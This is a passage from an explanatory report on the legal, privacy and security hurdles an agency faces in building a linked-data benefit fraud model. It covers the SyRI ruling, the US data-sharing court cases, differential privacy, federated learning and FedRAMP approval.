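The request is most likely to fail over the release of tax data. The agency can argue that a model that finds wrong claims helps it pay the correct amount, a purpose the tax code allows. But three years of claims means 3.6 million records, and staff who can check 1,000 claims a month will check only 36,000 in that time. A lawyer at the IRS could reasonably say that the agency doesn't need tax data on the other 3.56 million to decide anyone's benefit. If that view prevails, only Congress can change the answer. The agency could ask for a smaller sample or use federated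 learning, in which the data stay with their holders and only model parameters are shared. It would still need legal authority to use the data that way.

The matching agreement also requires the agencies to estimate savings from a model that they are not allowed to train until the boards approve the agreement. They could start from the results of a model trained on benefit records alone and guess how much the tax data would add, but the boards would have to accept a rough figure.

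Even with an extension, the agreement expires after 30 months, but a fraud model needs retraining for as long as it is in use. To compare a new model with the old one, the data scientist needs the original training and test data, which the agreement may require the agency to destroy. The agency can ask to keep a test set for longer, but it has to do so before the lawyers finish the agreement. If a supplier will build the model, the contract also has to prohibit the supplier from reusing the data.

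### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

European law also requires a use of data to be proportionate, even if parliament has approved it. The leading case on government risk models concerns System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law.

A group of public bodies, such as a city, the tax authority and the benefits agency, asked the minister for social affairs to approve a project in a particular area. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, education and health insurance. A separate organisation replaced names with codes, joined the files and ran a risk model over them. It then restored the names of people with high scores and passed their cases to the labour inspectorate, which analysed the cases further and reported the people it thought worth investigating. The government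 didn't tell people that it had reported them as a risk, and it kept the model and its indicators secret.

Dutch civil-society groups sued over SyRI, the state's system for detecting fraud, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The state kept the model secret, arguing that publishing it would help people evade it, so the court could not check how SyRI worked and people could not challenge their scores. The state had used the system only in poorer districts, so the court also saw a risk of discrimination by income or migrant background. No independent body reviewed a project before the minister approved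 it. The court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding force, and the government did not appeal.

In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud, so the state seems to have lost little when it stopped using the system.

The Dutch parliament had written SyRI into law in some detail. In the United States, a statute that clearly authorises a particular use of data will usually defeat an objection based on the Privacy Act, which is an ordinary statute. The court in The Hague, however, was judging the authorising statute itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise lets a national law permit an incompatible new use only if the law is necessary and proportionate. Without such a law, an organisation must weigh the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the data's sensitivity, the consequences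 for people and the safeguards. Statistics and scientific research get more freedom, much as they do under the American rules on matching.

The court rejected the law because it gave the public and the courts too little to check. The ruling did not ban linked data or risk models, and a law that allowed more scrutiny could survive a legal challenge. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new act on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

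### GAO's study of privacy guidance

Most of the US rules date from before machine learning was common in government, and agencies look to OMB to explain how the rules apply to it. In March 2026 GAO reported on how well OMB had explained this. GAO had convened 12 experts for three days in January 2025, and they named 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them.

Several of the risks apply directly to the linked fraud model. One is secondary use, which purpose limitation is meant to prevent. Another is aggregation, in which software combines harmless facts to infer a private one, such as an illness. A model can also help someone identify people in data that doesn't include names. And data may persist inside an AI system after the agency has deleted the original file, which would undermine the destruction date in a matching agreement.

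GAO set aside three challenges that OMB's guidance could not be expected to solve, such as gaps in the law. It compared the other ten with the guidance in force in January 2026 and judged that OMB had fully addressed two and partly addressed eight.

| Challenge | What OMB's guidance provides | Addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skills | Urges agencies to recruit and train people for AI work | Fully |
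| Protecting privacy at scale | Tells agencies to fund privacy, security and data management as AI use grows | Fully |
| Testing models on sensitive data | Requires tests before launch, but not ways to avoid exposing the data | Partly |
| Separating sensitive data from a product | Asks agencies to keep track of datasets, but not to isolate sensitive parts | Partly |
| Best practice | Covers privacy in AI that agencies buy, but not in AI that they build | Partly |
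| Measures and incentives | Encourages agencies to track performance, but has no measures of privacy | Partly |
| Public understanding of AI | Requires readable public strategies, but not details of privacy risks | Partly |
| Privacy technology | Calls for adequate computing and software, but names no privacy tools | Partly |
| Openness about data use | Requires public strategies, but not a method for assessing privacy in AI systems | Partly |
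| Accuracy against privacy | Encourages tests of how well purchased models perform | Partly |

The last challenge has no complete solution. The experts said that removing sensitive data often makes a model noticeably worse, because predictions in areas such as health and finance depend on intimate details. They mentioned technical aids such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can change a result, but noted that it also reduces usefulness to some extent.

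GAO rated documents rather than what agencies do in practice. OMB got full marks on skills for urging agencies to hire and train, although Brookings found that few federal job advertisements mention AI skills. GAO also didn't measure how many projects privacy rules have delayed or stopped. Its best evidence that agencies struggle comes from an earlier survey, in 2022, in which privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technology. Thirteen of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. Officials who don't know whether the law allows something have good reason to refuse, so vague guidance can stop lawful projects as well as let unlawful ones through.

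GAO recommended that OMB describe the known risks and fill the gaps, either through new guidance or by getting agencies to share what they have learned. OMB did not comment.

### The dispute over combining federal databases

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agency heads to give officials whom they or the president chose full and prompt access to unclassified records, to share and consolidate such records across agencies, and to withdraw internal guidance that hindered this. It also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

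An executive order can't repeal a statute, and this one applies only as far as the law allows. But it told agencies to review their Privacy Act notices and report on which ones to change. Since agencies write their own routine uses, the review gave the administration a way to widen data sharing without asking Congress.

The argument for easing these limits is that the government loses money while lawyers discuss each separate approval to match data. One agency often pays a person while another holds the fact that would have stopped the payment, such as the person's death. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full file of deaths, the Treasury said it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in wrong payments within five months.

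But the large figure covers fraud of every kind, and nobody knows how much of it agencies would catch by linking databases. The $31 million came from one well-defined check that Congress had specifically authorised, which suggests that agencies can get some of the benefit without general access.

Opponents argue that people gave each agency their data on particular terms and that the government is now changing those terms. They also worry that an intruder or a dishonest employee could take more from a combined database, and that errors will spread from one agency to the next. Courts have dealt with these arguments in several cases about particular data transfers, but none of the rulings described here decided whether the silos order itself is lawful.

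#### Citizenship checks on voters

The dispute over SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) began with a different order, on elections. Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of people who applied for benefits. The D.C. Circuit explained in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that for almost forty years the system mainly searched Homeland Security's own immigration records, normally for one person at a time. In 2025 the administration connected it to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches. A state can now upload a list of voters. Homeland Security sends their details to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each person matches its records and whether those records show that the person is a citizen.

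Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*, reported that SAVE had wrongly flagged a number of foreign-born citizens as possible noncitizens. One plaintiff had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it. Like the address that a caseworker overwrites, the record was good enough for its original purpose but unreliable for checking citizenship.

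In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the expanded system unlawful. She wrote that Congress had expressly prohibited the government from centralising Americans' personal information in this way, according to *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026). The appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but on 25 September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court let the system run while the appeal continues. The justices thought that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the Privacy Act, because it forbids anyone to restrict the sharing of citizenship information with Homeland Security "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. That reasoning doesn't apply to the fraud model, because the 1996 law covers only citizenship and immigration status.

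The same judge ruled on 9 October against the Justice Department's collection and analysis of data on millions of voters. On 2 November, in *Common Cause v. DOJ* (2026), she refused to suspend that decision during the government's appeal.

#### Taxpayers' addresses

The IRS agreed in 2025 to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* reported that the government's lawyers acknowledged that sharing on this scale was unprecedented. The lawyers relied on section 6103's exception for criminal investigations. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to halt the agreement, because the IRS must release some kinds of information when it gets a valid request.

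A valid request has to include the taxpayer's address, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real postal code. It released 47,289 records this way. A district judge held the disclosure unlawful in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), and the appeals court agreed on 8 September 2026. Raymond quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". An agency would have trouble using this exception to get bulk tax data for training a model, because the exception depends on requests about particular people under investigation.

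#### DOGE's access to personnel and Social Security records

Other cases concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff gained access to several agencies' databases in early 2025. On 20 October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by opening its records on federal employees to DOGE. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) quotes the judge, who found no support in the record for the claim that a plan to modernise technology had prompted such sweeping access. The article was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that welcomed the decision.

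The government has had more success in court over Social Security records. In April 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a temporary ban on DOGE's access to them, though the Supreme Court had already suspended the ban. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026), the court accepted that unauthorised access to such data is a real injury, like someone going through your wallet. But it held that the plaintiffs did not need a temporary ban because damages or a permanent order could remedy the harm later. Judge Robert King, who would have kept the ban, pointed out that Social Security had since admitted to giving the court false information and to several cases in which DOGE staff misused or mishandled records. The case is back with the trial judge, who has allowed an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her earlier orders, according to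 Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reports that a separate case by unions and veterans also went back to a trial court without a ban in place.

The government has won important rulings on what may continue while a case is pending, but has lost several on whether it followed the law. The losses matter more to an agency planning a model, because a project that starts under a temporary ruling may have to be undone. In the personnel case, the judge has yet to choose a remedy, and Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies of the data they still have. Deleting a copied file is straightforward, but if someone had already trained a model on it,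 the agency might have to retrain the model without those records or throw it away.

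## Training models without pooling the data

Because sharing records is difficult, engineers have looked for ways to learn from data without handing it over. An agency can delete names, add noise to what it releases, train the model where the data is held, or replace real records with artificial ones. These methods reduce the risk to the people described in the records, but they don't give an agency legal authority to use the data.

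### Why removing names is not enough

Ordinary facts can identify a person as well as a name does. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reported that 44% of people in that census were the only resident of their census block with their sex and age or age group. A census block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes figures. Someone with a marketing database of names, addresses, sexes and ages could match it to nameless census records to identify the people in them (re-identification) and learn everything else the records contain.

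Published totals can still reveal the individual figures behind them. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the government publishes only the number of beer workers in each town and the county totals for brewing and for bottling. Suppose North Bend has 70 beer workers, the county has 90 brewery workers, and the North Bend brewery is a listed company known to employ 50. Anyone can then work out by subtraction that the North Bend bottler employs 20 people and the South Bend brewery 40, even though every published figure covers two businesses.

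Trained models can also reveal whose records they were trained on, because they usually fit those records slightly better than new ones. Suppose an outsider knows the details of a neighbour's claim and enters them into a fraud model. If the model's confidence score is much higher than for similar claims, the neighbour's claim was probably in the training data. This is called membership inference. If the training data consist of past investigations, as in Amsterdam, the outsider has learned that the neighbour was probably investigated.

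The attack works best on unusual records and on models that have memorised details instead of learning general patterns. An agency can make it harder by limiting queries and returning a flag instead of a precise score, but these measures don't cap what a determined attacker could learn.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It applies to a procedure M that takes a dataset and produces a result with some randomness in it, such as a table with noise added or a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

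P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probability of any result stays almost the same whether or not one person's record is included. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the probabilities must be. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, they can differ by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a neighbour was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

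The number δ (delta) allows a small probability that this protection fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Suppose δ is one in a million and the dataset has a million records. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, yet on average it would expose one person completely.

The simplest example is a count, such as the number of people in a town who receive a certain benefit. One person can change a count by at most 1, so an agency can meet the definition with δ = 0 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|). The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. That is 14% of a count of 20, but 0.014% of a count of 20,000.

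The noise is the same size for both counts because it has to hide one person in either case. It barely affects national totals but can make figures for villages and small minorities unreliable. About one in twelve published counts would be off by more than five people, which matters a great deal if the true number is 20.

Each further release weakens the privacy protection. If an agency publishes 100 counts that could all include the same person, each with an ε of 0.5, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 50, which offers almost no protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the agency would have to give each count an ε of 0.005, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each count to 283.

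An agency can also train a model with differential privacy. At each step of training, the software works out how each record would change the model, scales down any change above a fixed limit, and adds noise to the sum. This makes rare kinds of fraud harder to learn, because the model sees only a handful of examples and the method limits the influence of each one. The agency also has to decide whether it is protecting claims or people. If someone claims every month, an ε of 0.5 per claim can add up to 6 per person over a year, which would allow that person's claims to make a given result up to e^6, or about 400, times more likely.

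Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about groups. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents described themselves as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can guess a particular resident's race with that confidence, whether or not the resident answered the census.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

The 2020 census was the first to use differential privacy. In the previous three, the Census Bureau used swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households in other blocks. After swapping records from the 2010 census, the bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks.

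Abowd and colleagues, many of them current or former bureau staff, reconstructed individual records from those statistics. They used a computer to find records that would produce the same totals as 34 of the published tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted, so an attacker could be certain they had rebuilt the bureau's swapped file for those blocks, with ages in bands. The team then matched the rebuilt records to files with names and used them to infer people's race and ethnicity.

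In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to an earlier version of this work, which claimed to re-identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives people different identities. This is a fair objection for blocks with several solutions, but it doesn't apply to blocks with only one.

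Across the whole population, simple guessing works about as well as the attack, as other critics pointed out. With accurate data on names, addresses and ages, the attack inferred race and ethnicity correctly 77.9% of the time, while guessing the most common answer in each block was right 76.6% of the time. But this guess is wrong for anyone whose race or ethnicity isn't the most common in their block. Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million such people who lived in blocks with one solution and were the only resident of their sex and age group. The attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of them, and 95% of those answers were correct. Guesses in proportion to each block's make-up were right only 20% of the time.

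The team also tested other protections on the 2010 data. The 2020 method reduced the attack's accuracy for these people to about 22%, roughly the same as guessing, while swapping half of all homes reduced it only to 78%. This is strong evidence that the old method exposed the people it most needed to protect, although the test covered only race and ethnicity, which are less sensitive than income or illness.

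The new method made the counts less accurate. It adds noise to them, then adjusts them so that none is negative and the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, compared the resulting errors with those found in any census.

| Source of error in a block's total population | Average error, in people |
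|---|---|
| People missed or counted wrongly | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as data entry and wrong locations | 1.5 |
| 2010 swapping | 0 |
| 2020 method, noise alone | 39.1 |
| 2020 method, after adjustment | 4.9 |

The median inhabited block has 23 residents, so an average error of 4.9 is large for a block, though errors in bigger areas are relatively small. The adjustment removes most of the noise but introduces some bias. The method tends to overcount small blocks by two or three people and undercount large ones. For counts of racial and ethnic groups, Kenny and colleagues found the new method about as accurate as swapping.

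Much of the political argument was about electoral districts. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) warned that local errors could add up to large, unpredictable biases, especially in small districts. Alabama claimed that the noise stopped it from drawing fair lines. Cianfarani and Cohen tested this claim on millions of computer-generated maps in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024). They found that strict legal thresholds can amplify the effect of the noise, but they found no support for Alabama's claim, at least for state legislatures.

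On 4 June 2026 the US government banned the method from its main statistical publications. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistics they publish. They must instead use coarsening, which means rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The bureau expects to publish less detail in some cases, particularly for small areas and groups.

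The department argues that the public should get accurate figures. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, bureau leaders have also argued that users can see rounding and gaps and allow for them. But the bureau also publishes how much noise it adds, so analysts can allow for that too, although the later adjustment makes this harder.

Dwork, who helped develop differential privacy, thinks the order will produce weaker protection, less useful statistics or both, and blames politics. She cites a think tank founded by OMB's director, Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would hide individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. Title 13 already prohibits publishing an identifiable person's status.

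The early results are mixed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had planned to start adding noise to some business statistics in summer 2026 but switched to grouping and rounding, which it says lets it publish more data while still protecting companies. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey of households, has had more trouble. In August the Census Bureau (2026) had no release date for the 2025 results because it was still assessing the order. It plans to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029 and to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

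Every user of differential privacy faces the choice made in the order. Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, argues that bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. That seems right, because mathematics can show how much accuracy is lost at a given ε but not whether protecting a village's privacy justifies that loss.

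### Why few agencies have adopted it

Khanna, McCormick and colleagues, who work for the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, knew of no prominent federal use of differential privacy apart from the census. *Challenges and Opportunities for Differential Privacy in the U.S. Federal Government* (2024) describes three obstacles they met when they explained the method to officials.

Many officials don't know about differential privacy or find it hard to trust. With older techniques, such as deleting sensitive columns, an agency prepares a dataset once and doesn't have to change the analysis. Differential privacy often requires rewriting the analysis, and its guarantee is probabilistic, which managers find less reassuring than encryption.

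Differential privacy is also hard to apply to large tasks. Technology companies tend to use it for narrow purposes, with specialists in charge. A government agency may publish hundreds of related figures from several sources, and a mistake at any step can leak information. The Census Bureau, for example, had to adjust related figures after the added noise made them inconsistent.

Khanna and colleagues thought the lack of official guidance was the most serious obstacle. Security officers could point to existing approvals for older techniques, even weak ones, but had none for differential privacy. Choosing an older technique was therefore safer for the officers, though not necessarily for the people whose records were in the data.

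The authors drew on their own experience and did not survey officials, so they can't show how common each obstacle is. They also overstate the method's protection when they call it robust to all attacks, because a large ε protects very little and a programming error can remove the protection altogether.

Guidance has improved since then. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which helps organisations judge suppliers' claims about differential privacy. It does not approve the method for any particular use. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which banned the method from its own statistics 15 months later. The ban doesn't apply to other departments or to models that an agency trains for internal use, but it may well discourage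 cautious security officers elsewhere.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same starting model to every agency. Each agency trains it on its own records and returns the new parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to agencies with more records, and sends the result back for another round. If agency k has nₖ records and parameters wₖ, and all the agencies together have N records, the new shared parameters are

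w = Σ (nₖ / N) wₖ

Suppose one agency has 900,000 records and arrives at 0.2 for some parameter, while another has 100,000 records and arrives at 0.6. The shared value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is close to the large agency's value and may be a poor fit for the small agency if its claimants differ from the large agency's.

The example also shows that parameters can leak. The large agency knows its own value and the average, so it can work out that the other agency's value was 0.6. Encryption that reveals only the sum of the contributions can hide each one when many agencies take part, but not when there are only two. Even with encryption, the finished model is open to membership inference unless the agencies add noise during training.

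Differences between agencies' data can stop the method from working. In *Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies* (Verma, Julier and Cirincione, 2018), researchers from IBM, University College London and the US Army's research laboratory tested it on images of handwritten digits divided among ten simulated agencies. Accuracy approached the 98.8% of a model trained on all the images together when they divided the images at random, but it was very poor when each agency had only one digit. They also tried passing one model from agency to agency, but it ended up recognising only the last digit it was trained on. Giving every agency 128 images of each digit, about 2% of the total, largely fixed the problem. Government agencies may find that hard to do, because the law may not let them exchange even 2% of their records.

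More recent results are better. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compares training methods across 25 health centres in the regions of NHS England. It scores each model by the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Models that each centre trained alone averaged 0.845, and federated models adapted to each centre averaged 0.872, the same as a model trained on pooled data. Federated training helped 24 of the 25 centres. This was presumably an experiment and not a working health service, since the researchers could pool the data for comparison.

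Federated learning can spread knowledge that an agency was supposed to keep to itself, even when it works well. *Federated Forensics* (2026) describes tests with four agencies, two of which held restricted material. When all four shared one model, the other two learned to recognise the restricted material as well as its holders did, without receiving any of it. The researchers added a software gate to keep restricted updates within the region entitled to them. It blocked all 50 restricted updates and let through all 100 permitted ones. The gate slightly lowered the two holders' scores on their own tests, by 0.017 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had no measurable effect on the other two agencies. For the gate to work, the agencies had to label every update correctly.

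It is hard to find a government agency that uses federated learning every day and has published measurements of how well it works.

### Different facts about the same people

Federated averaging is designed for organizations that hold the same kinds of facts about different people, such as hospitals with scans of their own patients. Government agencies more often hold different facts about the same people. For example, a benefits agency knows the earnings a claimant declared, and the tax authority knows the earnings an employer reported. Neither can train a model on the gap between the two figures because neither has both, and averaging the parameters of their separate models doesn't help.

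The agencies first have to work out which records belong to the same person, ideally without showing each other their full lists. This is called private record linkage. Replacing each Social Security number with a scrambled code isn't enough, because a computer can scramble all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and look up the matches. In a safer method, each agency scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a person on both lists has the same code on each, and neither agency can read the identifiers of people who are only on the other's list.

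Exact codes match only if the identifiers are identical. "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" produce unrelated codes, so agencies without a reliable shared number need methods that compare parts of names, and these reveal more. Wrong links are especially harmful in a fraud model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 monthly claims are linked to another person's tax record. In many of those 1,000 claims, the declared earnings will not match the reported ones, which is the mismatch the model is built to detect. Only 2,000 claims in the earlier example were wrong, so linkage errors could produce a large share of the flags.

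Once the records are linked, each agency can calculate part of a score from its own data and send only that part. This works if the score is a simple sum. A rule such as "flag any gap of more than £200" needs both agencies' figures at once, so the agencies have to apply it to encrypted numbers, which is slower and harder to check. Training also requires the benefits agency to send back information about the model's errors, which may reveal whose claims were wrong.

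For many purposes, a much simpler exchange would be enough. The benefits agency could ask the tax authority whether a claimant's reported earnings exceed the declared amount and get a yes or no. The agencies would then share only one fact about the claimant and could explain it to them.

### Synthetic data and secure research environments

An agency can also give developers synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Developers can use them to write and test software before anyone has permission to see real records, but they are less suitable for training the final model. If the generator copies real records too closely, it exposes people's private information. If it leaves out unusual records, it may remove the rare frauds that the model is meant to find.

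The Census Bureau's new rules make a similar distinction. According to Hart, staff may still use synthetic data to run simulations and develop code, but not as the final protection for published statistics. For example, researchers can write a program using synthetic records and then have it run on the real ones on a protected server.

A secure research environment lets approved people work with real records on computers that the agency controls. They can't copy the data, and staff check their results before release. The Census Bureau's research data centres work roughly this way. Outside researchers who use them may still add noise to their results despite the 2026 order, as long as they state that their views are their own.

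A secure research environment gives a data scientist the real data, with all its rare cases, so it is often the most practical way to find out whether a model is worth building. But checking a trained model for personal information is much harder than checking a table. A reviewer can see that a cell in a table describes only two people, but can't find a memorised claimant by reading a million parameters. The reviewer can try a membership inference attack on the model before releasing it, though a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. The agency can avoid the problem by keeping the model inside the environment, but then it has to bring every new claim there for scoring, on computers set up for research.

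## Security approval before and after a system goes live

A model that scores new claims every morning has to run on the agency's working systems rather than in a research environment. In the United States, a senior official must accept the security risk in writing before a federal agency may put the model on those systems. This acceptance, called the authorization to operate (ATO), covers the model and the databases, accounts and machines around it.

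### How a system gets its ATO

Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework, a procedure written by NIST. Staff first rate the harm that could result from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data or software) or availability (the system stops working). Each gets a separate rating of low, moderate or high, and the system's overall rating is the highest of the three.

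For the claims model, a leak of earnings and medical evidence could seriously harm claimants, so confidentiality would probably be rated moderate. Integrity would probably be moderate too, because someone who could alter the scores could steer investigators away from a fraud ring. Availability might be rated low, since staff could choose claims by hand for a week. The system would therefore be moderate overall. If the agency later let the software stop payments by itself, a tampered model could leave thousands of people without money for food, and the rating might rise to high.

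The rating determines which controls the agency starts from. A control is a safeguard, such as encrypting stored records or closing the accounts of staff who leave. NIST's standard sets contain 149 controls for a system rated low, 287 for moderate and 370 for high, and staff adjust the set to fit the system. If the agency's data centre already has guards and backup power, the claims system inherits those controls and the project team doesn't have to build them. The team writes a security plan describing how the system meets each control.

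An assessor then compares the plan with the real system by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. Suppose the assessor finds that two former employees can still log in and that nobody reads the security logs. The team can close the accounts that day and add the unread logs to a list of known weaknesses, with a deadline for fixing the problem. The official reads the findings, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it. Approvals have traditionally lasted about three years, though an agency with good monitoring can replace the fixed term with a continuing approval.

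An official who approves a system would have to answer for a leak, but seldom faces consequences when a project waits six months. This probably makes officials wary of unfamiliar technology, as Khanna and colleagues noticed with differential privacy.

An ATO is no evidence that the model is any good. A fraud model with a precision of 8% can meet all 287 controls.

After launch, staff scan for weaknesses, install patches and report problems to the official. They also watch for significant changes, after which the assessor may need to review part of the system again. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* uses NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system".

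### Approved systems that keep changing

The assessor may examine the system in March. By June, the data scientist may have retrained the model, the claims may have changed, and someone may have reworded a chatbot's instructions. The table shows how a security officer would probably treat some common changes and how each affects the output.

| Change | Likely security review | Effect on the output |
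|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer claims | Little or none, as the software and connections stay the same | May change which people staff investigate |
| New threshold for flagging claims | None | More or fewer investigations |
| New wording in a chatbot's instructions | Little or none | May change every answer |
| Upgrade of a software library | Some testing | Usually none |
| New feed of tax data | New assessment of the connection and the data | Probably better flags |
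| Permission for the software to alter payments | New assessment, perhaps a higher rating | Errors reach claimants directly |

The approval process works as it should in the last two rows. In the others, the amount of review has little to do with the effect on the public, because the process was built for software whose behaviour changes only when a programmer changes the code.

Treating every retraining as a significant change would not work. If the agency retrains monthly and a review takes four months, the model in use is always out of date, and staff have a reason to stop retraining it. It would be better for the official who approves the system to approve the retraining procedure in advance. The security plan would name the permitted data sources, the tests a new model must pass, the person who signs it off and the way to restore the old one. Staff could then retrain within those limits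 and would need further approval only to go outside them.

This arrangement depends on the agency controlling the model. If a supplier runs it, the agency may not know about changes unless the contract requires the supplier to report them.

### FedRAMP and shared cloud services

Many agencies would run the claims model on rented computers, or rent the model itself as a cloud service. FedRAMP exists so that agencies don't each have to assess the same service from scratch. In its traditional route, a company hires an independent assessor and finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The agency reviews the evidence and approves the service for its own use. FedRAMP then carries out a final review and lists the service on a public marketplace, so that other agencies can reuse the evidence.

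Each agency still has to issue its own ATO. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to prevent confusion with agency ATOs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). An agency that puts its claims model on a certified cloud inherits the cloud's controls, but it has to assess the model, data feeds and staff accounts itself.

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. By mid-2024, it had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to FedRAMP (2025). Nearly 90 services were waiting when fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that final approval was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and that a new company could expect the whole process to take two or three years. It also found that, to meet its requirements, companies had built separate government versions of their products that cost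 more and worked less well.

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a new route called 20x. Under the old route, a company describes its security in long written documents. Under 20x, it must show, largely through automated tests, that it meets a list of Key Security Indicators. For example, a company might have software check every hour how many accounts lack two-factor login, instead of writing a paragraph on its login policy. The company also no longer needs an agency to sponsor it.

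### How much of the speed came from 20x

GSA (2025) announced in August that FedRAMP had reached 114 approvals for the fiscal year by July, more than double the previous year's total. It estimated that an approval now took about five weeks, down from more than a year, and attributed the change to 20x.

Apparently none of the 114 approvals came through 20x. FedRAMP (2025) had counted 104 approvals by late June and added ten in July, which makes 114, but its total at the end of July was 118. The difference of four matches the first four pilot approvals under 20x, which went to Flock Safety, InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. The table's figure for fiscal 2024 comes from Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

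| Period | Approvals by the old route | Approvals through 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 49 | Did not exist |
| Fiscal 2025, to the end of July | 114 | 4 |
| Fiscal 2025, whole year | 131 | 13 |

Even over the whole year, only 9% of approvals came through 20x. The old route got faster for two other reasons. By December 2024, three months before 20x was announced, FedRAMP had decided to clear its backlog and had moved nearly all its staff to that work. Its board also narrowed the final review, so that reviewers would check that agencies had the information to judge the risk instead of trying to remove all risk themselves.

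The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's review of a finished package, which under the old route arrives after an agency has approved the service. The company's preparation and the first agency's assessment take additional time.

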